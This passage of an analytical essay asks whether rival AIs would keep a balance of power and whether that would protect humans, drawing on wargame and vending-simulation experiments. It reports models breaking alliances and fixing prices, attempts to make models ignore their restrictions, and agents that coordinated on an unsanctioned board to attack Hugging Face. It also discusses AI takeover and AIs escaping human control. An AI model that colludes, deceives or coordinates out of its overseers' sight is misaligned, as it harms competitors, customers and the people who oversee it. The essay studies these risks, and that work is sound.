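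Concessions may have had little value in the game, so this result may be only weak evidence against the idea that AIs would settle to avoid the damage of a war. A player that gave up territory could not make its rival keep a promise in return, and a player that fought on faced no real destruction. The models also could not merge or trade.

In the games about a rising and a declining power, the models always reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted, much as in a preventive war. But the scenario text for the rising power included the line "this opportunity may not come again", so it is hard to know how much of this reasoning was the models' own. Payne also told the models what kind of leader to play, and described one leader as unpredictable. A model that acts unpredictably after reading this may just be following its instructions.

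### Alliances that don't hold

Payne's games have only two sides, so the models can't form a coalition against the leader. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tests models on a board game in which seven powers compete for control of Europe. Players have to negotiate because each needs others' help to expand, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. A power can lose everything, and a player who controls more than half of the supply centres wins outright.

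The models broke between 60 and 78 per cent of their promises to support another player or attack with it. They kept more of their promises to defend another player or stay neutral. Unreliable support would be a problem for a balancing coalition, because its members have to fight together. Even if each of three allies had an independent 40 per cent chance of joining the fight, the chance of all three joining would be only about 6 per cent. An agreement to divide territory may be easier to keep, since each side mostly has to leave the other alone.

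The models were also more likely to betray their neighbours, who are natural allies early in the game but competitors later. The weaker members of a coalition might likewise betray one another once the leader is gone.

Models could sometimes manipulate one another too. In separate tests, lies worked 11 per cent of the time, and attempts to get a model to ignore its normal restrictions worked 31 per cent. If stronger AIs had similar weaknesses, a leader might be able to break up a coalition without attacking it. But many of the opponents were small models such as Mistral-Small and Devstral-Small, which may be much easier to fool than the AIs that would matter in a real contest.

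Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 were aggressive, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more diplomatic, and Mistral-Small was hard to predict. A coalition's stability might therefore depend on which models are in it.

In an earlier tournament by Payne and Alloui-Cros, cooperation also depended on the opponents. Models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, a game in which both players do better if they cooperate than if they both refuse, but each gains by exploiting the other's cooperation. Strategies that scored well became more common in later rounds. OpenAI's models cooperated readily and did disastrously among hostile players. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished those that betrayed it. This kind of selection could remove peaceful AIs even if most AIs started out peaceful.

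### Price cartels

Business competition is gentler, because a firm can lose customers without being destroyed. The company Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run vending machines for a simulated year. In its competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade and send money. A run lasts about 2,000 turns, according to slides from a talk at AI Engineer (2026).

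In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, they ended the year with about $7,400, $7,000 and $3,200 respectively, or about 42, 40 and 18 per cent of the total. None was eliminated. The agents knew that their competitors were AIs, but not which models they were.

The three AI models soon discussed fixing prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and then sold below it.

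An example shows why such agreements are fragile. Suppose two machines sell 100 drinks a day between them, and each drink costs $1 to supply. At a price of $3, each machine sells 50 drinks and makes $100. If one cuts its price to $2.50 and takes all the customers for a day, it makes $150. If the other then matches the price, each makes $75 a day. The cheat gains $50 the first day but loses $25 every day after that, so it is worse off overall by the third day of matched prices. Near the end of the year, the rival may have no time left to respond, which makes cheating profitable.

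Even a stable cartel is very different from a balancing coalition. Its members agree to stop competing so they can charge customers more. This may keep weaker firms in business, but it doesn't limit the strongest firm unless the agreement also caps that firm's sales or growth.

### Different versions, different tactics

Some versions of the same developer's models have colluded more than others. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel and sold goods to desperate competitors at a markup. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less often than earlier models, and performed worse.

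Some of the old behaviour came back with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it was the only model to propose price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. It also formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations.

Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This is a small example of one agent gaining power over another through trade. The power an agent could gain was limited, because the agents cannot buy the company that runs the simulation or use their profits to build better AIs.

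These differences matter for any balance that depends on AIs' willingness to cooperate. An update that makes one AI more willing to cheat could upset the balance even if that AI's resources stay the same. The others might take a while to notice, since they would be relying on how the older version behaved.

The agents are still poor at running this business, which is another reason to be careful. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the solo version. Claude Opus 5 averaged only about $11,200 over five solo runs. More capable agents might find better ways to keep a cartel together or drive competitors out.

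### When agents were on the same side

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cyber test. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found one another on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research learned over six days at OpenAI. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the board later handed its work to a successor with more computing resources. The successor assigned jobs to other agents, and the group made its own rules for managing the work.

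This shows that many agents from one developer can coordinate on a large scale without a human organising them. But the agents in the Silo-Bench experiment often failed to combine their information, even though they shared a model and a goal. Newer models, more time or a better way to share work might explain the difference.

But the agents in this incident came from one developer and were working on the same test, so they had much less reason to fight than rival AIs would. The incident therefore didn't test whether agents with opposing goals can coexist. It is better evidence that one side in a contest might consist of many agents acting together, although most of the agents didn't use the board. If there were at least 20,000 in total, no more than 6 per cent did.

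The unsanctioned board also shows that agents can cooperate through a channel their developer didn't intend. Rival AIs might use such a channel to hide a coalition, or the strongest AI might use one to hide preparations for an attack.

### Why real rivals may behave differently

The experiments are much too short to show that a balance lasts. Ten agents surviving for 15 days is weak evidence that they would survive for a year.

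Winning also gives the agents little lasting power. In the simulated towns, only a vote can create a new agent, and no town managed to add one. A vending agent can't use its profits to run more copies of itself. In the earlier models of growth and conflict, a lead becomes dangerous when an AI can use what it has gained to gain more. These experiments mostly leave that out, so they probably understate how easily one AI could take over.

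The games may also overstate how likely conflict is, because they end. A player on the last turn has no future trade to lose by breaking a promise, but an AI that expects to deal with its rivals for centuries can lose a lot. This may explain GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines. Real AIs might still face something like a deadline if one of them was about to gain a decisive lead.

The agents were mostly pursuing aims that the experimenters had given them, such as making money or leading a country. An AI with a strong goal of its own might take more care to preserve its power, or might be more willing to trade to get what it wants. The experiments can't show which, because telling an agent to win doesn't give it anything it wants to do after winning.

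It is also hard to tell whether the models are reasoning strategically or imitating their training text. They learned from human writing, including books about nuclear strategy, and may repeat arguments for deterrence or preventive war because those arguments are common there. Models from different developers probably learned from much of the same text, so their behaviour in a mixed group doesn't show what would happen among AIs that had learned in very different ways.

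Small changes in the instructions may affect how AI agents behave as much as the conflict itself does. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were much more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but their behavior also depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation. Researchers would have to run the same contest many times with different descriptions to separate the effects of goals from those of wording.

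Some models may also recognise that the contest isn't real. A model might be more willing to cheat if it thinks nobody will get hurt, or behave better if it thinks someone is testing it. We would need to know which effect is present before using the model's behaviour in the contest to predict what it would do with real weapons or factories.

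## Would a lasting balance among AIs protect humans?

A balance of power protects the agents that hold the power. Poland disappeared while its neighbours kept one another in check, and humans could likewise lose everything even if no AI ever defeated another. But humans might live well under a single AI that cared about them. Even if we could prove that a balance among AIs would last forever, we would not know whether people could live in it.

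### One gamble or many allies

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being *aligned*, meaning that its goals match human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humans have a 10 per cent chance of a good result. If a large population of AIs survives instead, about a tenth of them will be aligned. They tentatively conclude that many AIs would be safer than one. Humans might survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs were aligned, and even if too few were, humans might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do.

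The size of this critical mass matters a great deal because, in a large population, some AIs are almost certainly aligned, but most are almost certainly not. The table shows the chance of reaching two possible thresholds if each AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned.

| Number of AIs | At least 5% aligned | At least 20% aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
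| 100 | 98% | 0.2% |

Whether a hundred AIs are safer than one depends on what share of them must be aligned to protect humans. A hundred are much safer if 5 per cent is enough, but much more dangerous if it takes 20 per cent, in which case ten are better than either. Nobody knows the real threshold, which would depend more on the aligned AIs' power than on their number.

The 10 per cent chance that a single winner would be aligned may also be too high. An aligned AI might refuse to attack its rivals, which would make it less likely to win a war. If an aligned AI were half as likely to win as a misaligned one, the chance that the winner was aligned would fall to about 5 per cent.

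### What if all the AIs have the same flaw?

The AIs' chances of being aligned may not be independent. Developers use similar training methods and much of the same text, so a mistake that makes one AI misaligned could do the same to all of them. In the extreme case, either every AI is aligned or none is. The chance that at least one of a hundred AIs is aligned would then be 10 per cent, the same as for a single AI.

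A partly shared flaw seems more plausible. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the usual training method makes every AI misaligned, and that otherwise each AI has an independent 20 per cent chance of being aligned. Each AI's overall chance of being aligned is still 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one of ten is aligned falls from 65 to 45 per cent, and adding more AIs cannot raise it above 50. Extra AIs help only against mistakes that differ from one AI to another, so a developer that copies the leader's methods adds little protection.

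Humans might still get several tries at aligning AI. Beren Millidge points out that if the first AI can't take over, people can learn from its faults and do better with the next. He thinks researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without first seeing it or its predecessors. After a few years of trial and error, they had methods that worked fairly well. But learning from earlier AIs helps only while humans train the new ones and the old ones don't stop them.

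### Allies, enemies and bystanders

Ten aligned AIs among a hundred equally powerful ones could have a lot of influence if the other 90 split into two equal blocs. Each bloc would need the ten to win, so the ten could demand protection for humans in return for their support. They would have much less influence if the 90 agreed that humans were in the way. AIs with opposing goals could easily agree on that, since an AI that wants to build telescopes and one that wants to build computers would both want the metal in a city.

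A large population of AIs also makes it more likely that at least one is misaligned. If any misaligned AI could kill everyone, for example with a pathogen, humans would need every AI to be aligned. Even if each AI had an independent 90 per cent chance of being aligned, there would be only a 35 per cent chance that all of ten were, and almost no chance that all of a hundred were. Millidge compares misaligned AIs to criminals, whom a society can contain as long as most people cooperate. He thinks aligned AIs could contain misaligned ones in the same way if there were enough of them and defence were at least about as easy as offence.

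Humans could also die in a war between AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this becoming a "civilian casualty" of AI conflict, and accept that if such wars were likely enough, the one-time risk of a single AI taking over might be safer. Suppose war among the AIs has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each year. Humanity's chance of survival would fall below 10 per cent after about 230 years, or after about 2,300 years if the annual risk were 0.1 per cent. A balance could therefore be safer for people alive today but more dangerous for humanity in the long run, unless the wars became rarer.

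### Would AIs respect human property?

In the cases discussed so far, protecting humans depends on at least some AIs caring about them. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argues that shared values matter much less than shared law. He compares living among far more capable AIs to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they look for people they like, low prices and protection from theft, and needn't care much about what the locals value. If the AIs used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, people could live comfortably on their savings, though they would not be at the centre of events.

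In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many of a person's descendants alive among much richer neighbours. If humans kept 1 per cent of an economy that grew a thousandfold, they would have ten times as much as the whole world has now. But he notes that richer people might outbid others for scarce things such as a sea view. AIs could also outbid humans for land and energy, so people might be unable to afford farmland even if they could afford a thousand robots.

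We still need a reason why AIs strong enough to take human property would leave it alone. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), argues that each AI would fear being the next victim. His example is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, not counting federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse.

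Suppose ten AIs own 100 units each and humans together own another 100. If the AIs divide the humans' property equally, each will have 110. This isn't worthwhile for an AI if it creates a risk of more than about 9 per cent that the AI will later lose everything in the same way. If humans owned only 1 unit, a risk of 0.1 per cent would be enough to deter the AIs. So even a very small risk could protect humans if they owned little compared with the AIs. But if the AIs were certain that the same thing would never happen to them, they would gain by taking even that 1 unit.

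### Agreements that leave humans out

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI stealing from humans wouldn't worry other AIs. Nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking his hens' eggs. Two AIs could likewise respect each other's property without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who would have little to trade and couldn't put up much of a fight. The AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds or build a compromise agent together, but humans could do neither because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

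The supplement also describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and control over all the big decisions. We can't predict when or how the humans there would take control, but it is hard to believe the mice would keep it. A law that gives the weakest party nearly everything needs someone strong who wants to enforce it. Aligned AIs could help here by checking the agreements on humans' behalf and insisting that humans be included.

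Assadi accepts that AIs might switch to a rule that protected only AIs, or only those best at coordinating. But he thinks the switch would be hard if AIs joined the human economy gradually. AIs are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so for a long time they would work alongside humans and own property under the same laws. He also doubts that AIs could coordinate perfectly, since they would still keep secrets and have trouble making binding promises.

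Assadi compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on the beach. Amazon is far better at coordinating, yet the man's property is safe. But the man lives under a state with police and courts that Amazon can't defeat, so Assadi is assuming much of the protection he is trying to explain. His own clearest example of one group gaining by taking everything from another is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where Europeans suddenly met people who had very different technology and shared no legal system with them.

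AIs might have a better reason to protect the weak if they expected to become weak themselves. Workers respect pensioners' savings partly because they hope to retire one day. An AI will never become human, but newer AIs may soon make it obsolete, and a rule that let the strong take from the weak would then apply to it too. An AI that could keep upgrading itself would have less reason to worry about becoming obsolete.

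Humans could try to join the agreement while they still have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under today's law humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best to disempower or destroy the other. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that both sides can benefit from many small deals. Assadi supports similar rights, but points out that Salib and Goldstein assume AIs will want to buy human labour. If AIs stop needing it, humans will again depend on AIs being willing to leave human property alone.

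### Does competition favour AIs that ignore humans?

A balance might begin with many friendly AIs and gradually lose them. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will favour selfish AIs, an argument Boudry and Friederich describe and then criticise in *The Selfish Machine?*. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and spread, and they pass these differences on. Hendrycks expects AIs to meet all three conditions. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or between partners who return favours, and he thinks these are unlikely to apply to AIs far more capable than humans. An AI that spends resources on humans has less left for growth, so AIs that don't should gradually replace it.

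How quickly this happens depends on how much the friendly AI gives up. Suppose a friendly AI and a selfish one start at the same size. The selfish one reinvests everything, while the friendly one spends a fraction *s* on humans and reinvests the rest, which lowers its growth rate by the same fraction. By the time the selfish AI has grown by a factor of *G*, it will be *G*ˢ times as large as the friendly one. The table shows the result when the selfish AI has grown a billionfold, which the Sun's energy would allow.

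| Fraction spent on humans | Friendly AI's final share |
|---|---|
| 1% | 45% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.003% |

Selection against AIs that support humans is weak if humans need only a little. After enough growth, a tiny fraction of an AI's resources could support everyone. The danger is greater earlier, while the AIs are still competing for the Earth, because leaving people their farmland and a liveable climate might take much more than 1 per cent of those resources. A friendly AI could use as little as possible on humans until growth slowed, provided that they survived until then. The AIs could also agree that each must use the same fraction of its resources on humans. This would remove the selfish AIs' advantage, but only if the others could enforce the agreement.

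Boudry and Friederich reply that selection doesn't always favour selfishness. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing, and so far humans also decide which AIs have successors. They agree that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. They also warn that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army might breed AIs to be lethal.

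In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where they don't. They are more worried that ecosystem scenarios are close. Their main objection to the comparison with dogs, as Boudry describes it in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is that people breed animals for traits like fur colour, which don't affect human control, but select AIs for cognitive ability, which does. Müller and his colleagues also warn that any imperfect attempt to wipe out feral AIs would favour the ones that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

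Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, because a chess program can only play chess. He accepts that some AIs will probably escape human control eventually, but expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, with obedient AIs helping the defenders.

The comparison with domestic animals is most reassuring while humans control AIs as breeders control animals. Rival AIs with their own power and goals are already outside that control. But such AIs might plan their own evolution, as Boudry and Friederich suggest. An AI that cares about humans has a reason to build successors that care about them too. If it always succeeded, competition would never make its descendants selfish, although selfish rivals could still outgrow them. If it sometimes failed, its descendants' goals might drift, and Millidge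 notes that almost any random change would move them away from human interests.

### Many rivals or one good AI?

Wu compares the worst, best and intermediate cases, and concludes that in each, humans would be better off with several AIs than with one. In the worst case, no AI cares about humans, so a single ruling AI could exterminate them whenever it liked. Rival AIs might stop one another from doing so, because human extinction could help a competitor more than it helped them. Humans might also recover some strength while the AIs were busy fighting. But rivalry would protect people only from deliberate extermination. Ten AIs that kept building power stations could unintentionally make the Earth too hot to live on, and none would want to be the first to stop.

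Even if every AI wants to help, Wu prefers having several to having one, because a well-meaning AI might misunderstand what people want and, for example, keep them happy with drugs. Other AIs could correct that mistake, but nobody could correct an AI that ruled alone. However, AIs that can block one another's mistakes could also block good decisions.

In the intermediate cases, a single ruler gives human interests some weight among its other goals, or several AIs differ in how much they help. Wu argues that humans under a single ruler could only accept what it decided, while humans among several AIs could join the friendly ones against the rest. Wu admits that they might lose, but thinks having a choice is better than having none. Some might reasonably disagree, since humans might fare better under a ruler that cared about them even a little than in a long war.

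The opposite view is that one well-aligned AI would be safer than many rivals. It would have no competitors to outgrow it while it spent resources on humans, and it could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. This view is compatible with the 10 per cent thought experiment, which is about an AI that probably isn't aligned. If humans had a 50 per cent chance of doing well in a balance among AIs, they should prefer a single ruling AI only if it was more than 50 per cent likely to be aligned.

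Millidge notes that many safety measures that would stop a misaligned AI from harming humans would also stop an aligned AI from removing its misaligned rivals. Better computer security, for example, makes it harder for any AI to take over, and so makes a world of many AIs more likely, even if one good AI would have been safer.
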